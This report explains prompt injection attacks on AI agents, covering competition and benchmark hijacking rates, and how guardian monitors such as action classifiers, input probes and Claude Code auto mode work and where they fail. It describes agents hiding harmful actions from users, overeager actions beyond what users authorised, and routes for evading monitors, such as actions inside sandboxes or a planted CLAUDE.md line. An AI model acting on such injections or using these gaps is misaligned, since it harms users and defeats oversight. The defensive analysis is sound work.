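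An early test of this kind is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It covers agents that call tools, but not coding agents or agents that operate a computer screen, and it doesn't check whether the agent hides the attack from the user. Fixed tests like this become outdated quickly because their attacks stay the same while models improve and attackers find new methods. Dziemian and colleagues point to research from 2025 in which attackers who adapted to their target got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Some tests become too easy to be informative. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming because several generations of its models had scored at or near the maximum.

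### The Gray Swan competition

A public competition avoids some of these problems, because people invent new attacks and revise them after seeing how the agent responds. In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues described one run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with help from several model developers and from government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

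Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare and home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that used a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Four scenarios came from a preliminary round, so the published rates for individual models are based on the other 37. The organisers replaced the models' names with random labels to discourage participants from concentrating on particular models.

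A participant filled in the injection, watched what the agent did and then chose whether to submit the attack for judging. Participants submitted about 68,000 of their attempts, but the published rates divide successes by all attempts. The success rate among submissions was about 12.8%, four times the rate among all attempts. Both rates are valid, but comparing this competition with another test requires knowing which kind of rate the other test used.

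| Model | Successful attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 |

The table shows five of the 13 models, including the most and least robust. Even Claude Opus 4.5 looks much less secure when hijackings are counted by scenario. Over about 12,000 attempts, participants hijacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. They hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

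These rates also understate how often the agents did what the attacker wanted, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's reply concealed it. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action about 16% of the time, and the reply concealed it well enough to count in roughly half of those cases. The most robust models took the harmful action 1 to 3% of the time. Concealment matters if the user can still undo the damage, but telling the user about leaked confidential files doesn't reverse the leak.

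Agents with ordinary tools were the easiest to hijack. Attacks on them succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. The researchers suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they were based on transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios may exaggerate the danger to agents in real use. The ranking varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

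### Capability and robustness

A more capable model might be better at recognising an attack, or better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. To see which effect was stronger, Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to hijack. But if capability and robustness were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

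The link is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, but they share a developer and probably much of their training. The researchers conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than its general capability. This fits the mixed results from the tool-poisoning experiments, in which some developers' newer models were safer and others' were more vulnerable. A customer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to hijack.

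### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, were the most widely effective, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds attacks that work on the hardest target may therefore need little extra effort to attack the rest.

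Some attacks worked on other scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They worked by getting the model to treat the injected text as a privileged instruction from the system. This suggests that many models share a weakness, perhaps because developers train them to follow instructions in similar ways.

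In the replays, an attack that had worked once often failed when the researchers repeated it on the same model. Repeats were relatively reliable in the Claude and GPT families, but even there the success rate was only somewhere above 50%. During the competition, the researchers judged each attack just once per model, so chance decided some of the results.

Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement may be because participants had written attacks specifically for the older model but not for the newer one.

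### What the competition can't measure

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to produce. But the rates may not be an upper bound for skilled attackers, because they average over all participants, including beginners. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert with the same information might succeed much more often than the average.

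Each agent also had only one turn to respond, although it could make several rounds of tool calls during that turn. The competition didn't test longer attacks, in which a real attacker might plant material that an agent encounters at several points in a long task, or send a second email after seeing what the first one achieved.

Most of the models ran without their "thinking" mode, which the organisers turned off to be fair to models that don't have it. The one direct comparison of its effect comes from the replays, where 35% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 without thinking and 30% with it. Thinking doesn't guarantee protection, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had it on and was still the most vulnerable model in the competition.

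The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect their models. The rates therefore describe the models without a guardian. Customers using the same models in a product with a filter might see fewer successful attacks.

### The benchmark that followed

Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions, and it collects successful attacks from them in a benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which it runs on new models. Anthropic publishes results from the benchmark in its system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, used a version with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. All the models tested used extended thinking. The main measure is the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, which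 was 2.0% for Opus 5.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 put the same probability at 4.8% for Opus 5. The model was the same, but the test now had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, including some from later competition rounds. Anthropic had also stopped reporting results for older models that participants had targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than models that nobody had targeted.

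Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks and biology. When a classifier flags a request, the system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the September results for Opus 5 may therefore partly reflect answers from Opus 4.8, which had done worse in the July version, with a hijacking rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts.

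The available breakdown suggests that this substitution mattered less than the new attacks. For Fable 5.1, one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that the older model handled, and four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself, so the rates were almost identical. This is only indirect evidence about Opus 5, but harder attacks are probably the main reason its score got worse. Either way, the difference between the two cards' figures doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are improving.

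Fable 5.1 had the best result in September, with a 1.0% chance of a hijacking within 15 attempts. That figure is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more or fewer would have changed it noticeably. Most of the successes came when the agent was operating a screen, where the chance within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. The overall figure therefore understates the risk for a company that lets an agent click through websites.

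The benchmark shares a weakness with AgentDojo. Its attacks are fixed between updates, so an attacker in the test can't adapt to a new model. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. It also uses Shade, an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios, which has done far better in some coding tests.

### Comparing developers

Hijacking rates differ much more between developers than between recent Claude models. In September, the most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% chance of being hijacked within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. In July, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

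Luna was the weakest of the GPT-5.6 models, at 43.9%. It was also the model used in the MemoryDojo experiments on poisoned memory and in most of the experiments on agents that copied a teammate's cheating. Those experiments still show how the failures happen, but the MemoryDojo rates in particular could be lower with a more robust model.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison. It proposed the original competition and publishes a ranking in which its models come first. But Gray Swan conducted the tests, and at least one difference in the conditions may have favoured Anthropic's competitors. The Claude models ran without protection aimed specifically at prompt injection, while Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may have included it. The gap is also so wide that modest changes to the test probably wouldn't close it.

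Other developers have started to use Gray Swan's tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the IPI competition and a later public challenge among the outside pre-release evaluations of the company's first open-weight model. The ranking will keep changing as developers replace their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, about ten weeks after the September card.

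### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

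For Opus 5 in September, p was 0.4%. With 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.996^15, or about 5.8%. The measured figure was 4.8%. Other models in the two system cards show the same pattern.

| Model and benchmark version | 1 attempt, measured (%) | 15 attempts, predicted (%) | 15 attempts, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
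| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1 | 37.6 | 20.0 |

The formula predicts too many successes for every model. Rounding could explain the gap only for Fable 5.1, since a published 0.1% might be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. Even if the true rate for Opus 5 in September was as low as 0.35%, the formula would still give 5.1%.

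The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent faces 100 scenarios, and each attempt has a 4% chance of success in ten of them and no chance in the other 90. The average success rate per attempt is then 0.4%, the same as for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the attacker has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in each weak scenario and still no chance in the rest, so the average is 4.6%, close to the measured 4.8%. Extra attempts add nothing in the scenarios where the agent is safe, and in the weak ones some of them come after the attacker has already succeeded. The real scenarios surely don't divide this neatly, but Fable 5.1's results for screens, coding and other tools show that the risk is uneven.

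Similarity between the attacks would have the same effect. If 15 attacks all depend on one trick and the model recognises it, they will tend to fail together, so the attacker gets far fewer than 15 independent chances. The published averages can't separate this effect from differences between scenarios. Both effects may be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured rate is only about half the predicted rate.

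An older result shows how far off the formula can be over many attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after eight tries and been nearly 100% long before the 200th. Anthropic's later tests of this kind use 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If the earlier test also used 14, all 200 attempts may have failed in three of them.

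Because of this unevenness, users can't tell their own risk from a published rate of 4.8%. Someone whose inbox resembles one of the ten weak scenarios in the example faces a 46% risk from 15 attempts, while someone else's assistant may be safe however many emails the attacker sends.

The formula can also predict too few successes. It assumes that the attacker learns nothing, but the people in the competition could see how an agent responded and change their next attempt. A real attacker may get less feedback, since a failed injection often produces no reply. Repeated attempts also make detection more likely.

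Attackers can spread their attempts across many people. If someone emails the same injection to 1,000 users, and each user's assistant has a 0.4% chance of following it, about four assistants will follow it on average, whether or not the results are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 98%. But the assistants may all run the same model with similar instructions, in which case most attacks could fail everywhere and an occasional one could work on a large share of the inboxes at once.

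## How guardian agents inspect and block actions

Attackers hijacked even the most robust models in the tests at least occasionally, so the agent a guardian monitors may no longer be working for its user. The guardian can inspect what the agent reads, the action it proposes, or the series of actions it has taken. Each kind of check misses something that another can catch, and the guardians that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented use more than one.

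### Input probes

An input probe inspects a tool result, such as an email or a web page, before the agent reads it. The probe estimates how likely the text is to contain an instruction aimed at the agent. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software around the agent can withhold the text, stop the run, or pass the text on with a warning.

In the inbox example, the probe receives the hostile email as soon as the mail program fetches it. A crude injection is fairly easy to recognise, but a threshold low enough to catch one that resembles routine business will also flag many legitimate requests.

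The probe doesn't predict what the agent will do next. It may flag an email that the agent would have ignored and pass one that the agent obeys. If the agent drifts into deleting newsletters, there is no hostile text for the probe to find. A probe on tool results won't inspect tool descriptions or configuration files unless a developer connects it to those too.

### Fixed rules

The software compares the name and inputs of each tool call the agent proposes with a list of fixed rules, then allows the call, denies it or asks the user. No model takes part in the decision, so the same call always gets the same result, regardless of what the agent has read in an email.

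A rule for the inbox might let the assistant read any message but require approval before it emails a new address. This would hold the stolen correspondence for approval, but it would also interrupt a user who wanted to reply to a stranger. The assistant could still hide an urgent email by marking it as read.

Users tend to loosen rules that interrupt them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any command that started a general-purpose programming language such as Python. In practice that allows almost anything, because the rule checks only the start of the command, not the program it runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and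 colleagues, 2026) found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had set the same kind of rule for Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Action classifiers

An action classifier is a model that receives a proposed tool call and some of the context, usually including the user's request. It judges whether the call is harmful and whether the user authorised it, then allows or blocks it, sometimes with a reason. In the inbox example, the user asked for a summary, but the assistant proposes to send old correspondence to an unknown address. The classifier can block that call even if its input doesn't include the hostile email.

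A vaguer request makes it harder for the classifier to tell whether an action is part of the task. If the user had asked the assistant to "deal with" the unread mail, forwarding a message might be part of the job. The classifier also checks only tool calls, so it can't detect when the assistant leaves an important message out of its summary. If it checks one call at a time, it will probably miss gradual drift.

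### Monitors that keep a history

A history-keeping monitor compares the agent's whole sequence of actions with the task, or with a policy that covers several steps, such as a ban on sending anything out after the agent has opened a confidential file. It can raise an alarm or block the latest action, but it can't undo earlier ones.

The monitor could detect that the inbox assistant read a stranger's message, searched for emails it didn't need for the summary, and then addressed an email to someone new. It could also detect the fortieth deletion in a task that didn't require deleting anything.

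Such a monitor depends on its records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier study that replayed existing agent logs through one. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. Records of where text came from also have to be hard to fake. In the same study, a single planted line stopped a simple origin check from flagging most of the runs it would otherwise have caught. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool result to the call that produced it, instead of trusting the origin stated in the text.

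The monitor also needs a reliable copy of the task, which the agent's context may no longer contain after the software compresses it. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the compressed versions kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints, while a separate step that extracted and saved the constraints preserved most of them. Their own system records each movement of content between the agent's context, its memory and the outside world. In 240 runs with planted faults, it caught violations that logs of tool calls alone missed. Because the faults were planted, the test doesn't measure how common such failures are in real use.

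### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they scrutinised individual commands less closely than plans. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of the decisions about commands and file changes instead of the user.

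Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order for checking an action. The user's own rules apply first, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Claude can then read files and edit most project files without further review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Separately, an input probe scans tool results. When it detects a possible injection, it adds a warning to the agent's context but doesn't block the result.

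The classifier works in two stages. The first must answer yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reconsiders the same material, reasoning in writing. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
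| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6 | 17 |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses roughly three times as many dangerous actions. In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, which is closer to drift than to hijacking. Anthropic took its 52 examples of these from sessions where an employee had denied the action or a later review had flagged it. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

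In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user might have asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, without saying Claude could overwrite the code's shared history. At the time, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its default model is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has since added rules and information, so the current error rates may be different.

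The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach it. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

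Because of this restricted view, if a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude looks up the job number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from that search or Claude made it up.

The same restriction could help against poisoned memory. If the agent uses a tool to retrieve a planted note about forwarding invoices, the classifier doesn't receive the note, so forwarding an invoice looks unauthorised. It would also look unauthorised if the note recorded a genuine user preference. But the classifier reads a project's CLAUDE.md file, so an attacker who added a line there could presumably influence both the agent and its guardian.

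Delegation needs extra checks because a subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, and those instructions look like a user's request. The classifier reviews the task before Claude delegates it, checks the subagent's actions under the same rules, and reviews its work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the subagent's report, but with a warning attached.

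When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic has defined "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

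Anthropic scheduled auto mode to become the default on August 14, 2026, for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the current documentation, it is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, with some exceptions for organisations' own settings. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

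### Why most alarms can be false

A guardian that scores actions needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, ten of them hostile, and the guardian catches 90% of the hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

Only 9 of about 509 alarms (1.8%) are real, so a person who reviewed them all could easily fall back into approving everything.

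Most of the alarms are false because attacks are rare. If half of the 100,000 actions were hostile, as they might be in a test set, the same guardian would raise 45,000 real alarms and 250 false ones, so more than 99% would be real. To predict how a guardian will perform in use, a buyer needs its error rates and an estimate of how common attacks are.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless actions and caught 70% of hostile ones, it would raise about 57 alarms, 7 of them real, but three attacks would get through instead of one. That might be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but it would be a poor exchange for an agent that can make bank transfers.

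A false alarm is less disruptive when the agent can deal with it alone. In auto mode, the agent usually just has to retry once. OpenAI has a comparable guardian for Codex called Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether Codex may take actions outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times. The snapshot doesn't show whether the approvals and denials were correct.

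Retries also give a hijacked agent more chances to get past the guardian, which is partly why both companies limit repeated denials.

### Delay, cost and missing verdicts

Shah and Kathrotia report that their system's fixed checks took microseconds. Checks by a model take longer and cost more because each requires an extra model call. In Claude Code, each classifier request includes the proposed action and part of the session's history, and the agent has to wait for the answer. File reads and most edits inside the project skip the classifier, so the delay mainly affects shell commands and network operations. In August, Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for these requests. In some newer sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the agent's own model requests, without separate calls to the classifier.

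A guardian can also fail to return a decision. A system that "fails closed" then blocks the action, while one that "fails open" allows it. Failing closed is safer against an attacker, but it means a fault in the guardian can stop legitimate work. If the agent summarises email, the delay does little harm. But an agent that warns staff about a failing machine might do more harm by staying silent than by acting without a check.

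Claude Code mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the server should review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten such responses in a row it can stop the agent's turn. However, if the classifier is unavailable for the final review of a subagent's finished work, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before relying on it.

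When the classifier is unsure what the user has authorised, its instructions favour blocking. To clear a block on deleting files, the user has to name the files as well as give Claude permission to delete them. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish anything yet. But it rereads those limits from the session's history at every check, so it can lose a limit when the software summarises that history. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

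Asking a person is a useful fallback only if someone is there to answer. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches the limit on repeated blocks, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task.

### Actions that never reach the guardian

A guardian can inspect only the actions routed through it. If the agent writes a program and runs it, the program may contact the network without making a tool call for the guardian to inspect. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measured how much goes unchecked under different arrangements.

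They identified 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight system designs, one of which has no guardian. In some designs, a gateway checks tool calls as it relays them. In others, the agent's own software does the checking, or controls operate in the kernel, the core of the operating system. By their analysis, the simplest gateway checks one of the 15 routes, and an agent's built-in permission system checks five. A kernel-level guardian could check 13. Five routes remain unchecked by every design outside the kernel, even when those designs are combined.

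Toyoda and colleagues then had a script, without a language model, replay the same 15 actions in each design, and compared the guardian's records with the kernel's record of what had happened. A built-in permission system and a Microsoft gateway, used together, checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included network connections and file changes, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Combining the two approaches might have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers didn't test that.

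Guardians that cover more actions tend to get less information about each one. A kernel-level guardian may detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call caused it or what the user had asked for. That makes it hard to compare the action with the task. A gateway receives the full content of each request it relays, but no information about actions that bypass it.

Among the existing systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified, gateways were the largest group and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control. Their experiments covered four of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analyzing the designs. They also measured only whether a guardian checked an action, so a guardian with full coverage could still make the wrong decision every time.

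The guardians from Anthropic and OpenAI leave some actions unchecked by design. Auto-review doesn't check what Codex does inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes code that calls several tools. The classifier reviews this code once before it runs, but doesn't review the individual calls.

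### Independent guardians and their oversight

Gartner proposes a "neutral, trusted guardian agent layer" for agents that work across several companies' platforms (quoted by Orchid Security in The Hacker News, 2026). The customer would own this layer, and all agents would have to go through its several guardians, which would do separate jobs. Gartner acknowledges that the layer is difficult to build because agent platforms still lack standard interfaces. Orchid warns that gateways can become "both a bottleneck and a false comfort" if teams bypass them.

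Security companies already sell or give away separate guardians. *The agent itself has become its own entity to secure* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes AI Guardian, a free tool for Macs from the security company Bitdefender. Bitdefender claims that the tool can, among other things, block prompt injections, altered MCP tools and unauthorised access to passwords before the agent acts. This is the company's description of its own product, not evidence of how many attacks it stops.

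An outside company has less reason to overlook an agent's faults, but its guardian may have less information about the task. An agent's developer can give its own guardian the user's messages and project details, while an outside gateway may receive only the tool calls. A guardian from another company may also fall for the same attacks as the agent. In the replays after the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust model often worked on other developers' models too. Giving the guardian different information from the agent may matter more than which company makes it. Auto mode's classifier and its agent come from the same company, but the classifier doesn't receive the web page or email that may have hijacked the agent.

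One objection to guardians is that they give attackers a second model to target. Shah and Kathrotia point out that any model-based check that reads untrusted content is exposed to prompt injection, unlike a fixed comparison. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review, a guardian model, approved commands it should have stopped.

How much this matters depends on what the guardian can do and what it replaces. If it can only veto actions that would otherwise go ahead, a misled guardian leaves the user no worse off than having no guardian, unless the user has become less careful because of it. A guardian that approves actions in place of a person can let through something the person would have stopped. OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since turning it on doesn't widen the sandbox or give Codex network access,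 but the user still depends on the reviewer's judgement. A guardian that can change other agents' permissions is riskier still, because an attacker who controlled it could grant access as well as withhold it.

One way to reduce the exposure is to have a model gather facts and a fixed rule make the decision. For the inbox, the model could identify the recipient of each outgoing message and check whether the user had named that person, and the rule could block messages to anyone the user hadn't named. An attacker might still get the model to report the wrong facts, but couldn't use persuasion to get an exception to the rule.

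Gartner recommends monitoring and logging guardians ("robust metagovernance controls", as quoted by IT Brew), which would help to reveal such failures. Shah and Kathrotia recommend saving the prompt and output of each model-based check so that an auditor can review them later. The agent must not be able to edit this log. Auditors would also need to review a sample of the actions the guardian approved, because an attack that gets past it produces no alarm.

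## How much guardian agents reduce hijacking in tests

Testers measure how much a guardian helps by running the same attacks on an agent with and without the guardian and comparing the success rates. The drop depends on how good the guardian is, how vulnerable the agent was to begin with, and how hard the attacker tried. In one 2026 test of Claude Opus 5 with safeguards on, attackers never succeeded, but in another they succeeded in 18% of attempts.

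### Browser agents in auto mode

The best results come from Anthropic's September 2026 test of agents that use a web browser. It has 110 scenarios that the models never saw in training, and the attacker makes ten attempts in each. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, either in a screenshot or in page text, and a program checks whether the injection worked. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, first without safeguards and then in auto mode, which combines input probes with a classifier that judges proposed actions.

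Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none in auto mode. A July version of the test, with 129 scenarios, included some models that were much easier to hijack. The table shows results from both versions with the models' thinking mode on.

| Model and test | No safeguards, attempts (%) | No safeguards, scenarios | Auto mode, attempts (%) | Auto mode, scenarios |
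|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 2.64 | 10 of 110 | 0 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 2.09 | 7 of 110 | 0 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 6.04 | 18 of 110 | 0.09 | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 3.70 | 11 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5, July | 29.7 | 71 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 31.5 | 81 of 129 | 0.08 | 1 of 129 |

The result for Opus 4.8 is the strongest evidence that auto mode works. About 400 of the 1,290 attempts on that model succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with them. The result for Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence because only 29 attempts succeeded without auto mode. A guardian that missed one attack in ten would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 29 (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05), but it would have let through about 40 of the attacks on Opus 4.8.

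The comparison doesn't show how much turning on auto mode helps a Cowork user, because Anthropic published no browser results for the input probes alone. Cowork always runs those probes, so the version without safeguards exists only in the test. Turning on auto mode adds the classifier. The results also cover only attacks and don't count the ordinary browsing tasks that auto mode interrupted.

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded against an older model. As in the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's cyber and biology classifiers could pass a session to an earlier model, a step called fallback. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the attempts on Fable 5.1, or about 120, and 20 of those attempts succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled about 920 attempts without fallback, and eight (less than 1%) succeeded. The one attack that got past auto mode in September, in the test of Fable 5, also succeeded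 after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and classed them all as low severity.

The attackers developed the September attacks by testing them on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran the same attacks on newer models. This probably makes the newer models look safer than they are, since nobody had tailored the attacks to them. It also means that nobody revised an attack after auto mode blocked it. Anthropic called the browser test adaptive in July, but in September it dropped the word and described the browser test separately from the tests in which attackers refine their attempts.

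### What zero successes can prove

A guardian can have a low but real failure rate and still stop every attack in a test. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 1,100 fail is (1 − p)^1,100. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,100) ≈ 0.0027

A true success rate of about 0.3% would therefore still be compatible with the result for Fable 5.1.

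But the attempts probably weren't independent. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and they fell in only ten scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, they would have fallen in about 26. Successes in the Gray Swan benchmark were similarly uneven. This means that ten attempts in one scenario provide less evidence than one attempt in each of ten scenarios.

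The more cautious calculation treats each scenario as a single trial:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/110) ≈ 0.027

By this measure, an attacker with ten attempts might still succeed in up to 2.7% of scenarios like these. This limit applies to scenarios, while the first applies to single attempts. Both assume that the attacks in the test resemble the ones an agent will meet in use, so neither limits how often a new method of attack will work.

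### Coding agents and a trained attacker

Anthropic's coding tests use a more persistent attacker, an automated tool from Gray Swan called Shade. It searches for attacks that work and improves through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success) and insights from human testers. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with older Claude models as its targets. It then stops the training and has Shade attack each newer model in those 40 scenarios, making 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic also published results for a stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

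| Model (thinking on) | First attacker, no probes (%) | First attacker, probes on (%) | Stronger attacker, no probes (%) | Stronger attacker, probes on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 2.05 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 2.42 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 0.39 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Input probes reduced the share of the first attacker's attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 27 to 11. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without probes and 18.21% with them. Even with the probes on, it hijacked Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios and averaged about 36 successes per scenario.

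The probes reduced successful attacks by almost as large a percentage against the stronger attacker. On Opus 5, the reduction was about 85% in the first test and 80% in the second. But an 80% reduction gives little protection when nearly every attack would otherwise succeed and the attacker can try 200 times.

The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less. They reduced the stronger attacker's successes by only about a fifth, and by less than a tenth when the model's thinking mode was off. The attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may look less like injections, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this. Sonnet 5 was the hardest model to hijack without probes, but Fable 5.1 had the lowest hijacking rate with them.

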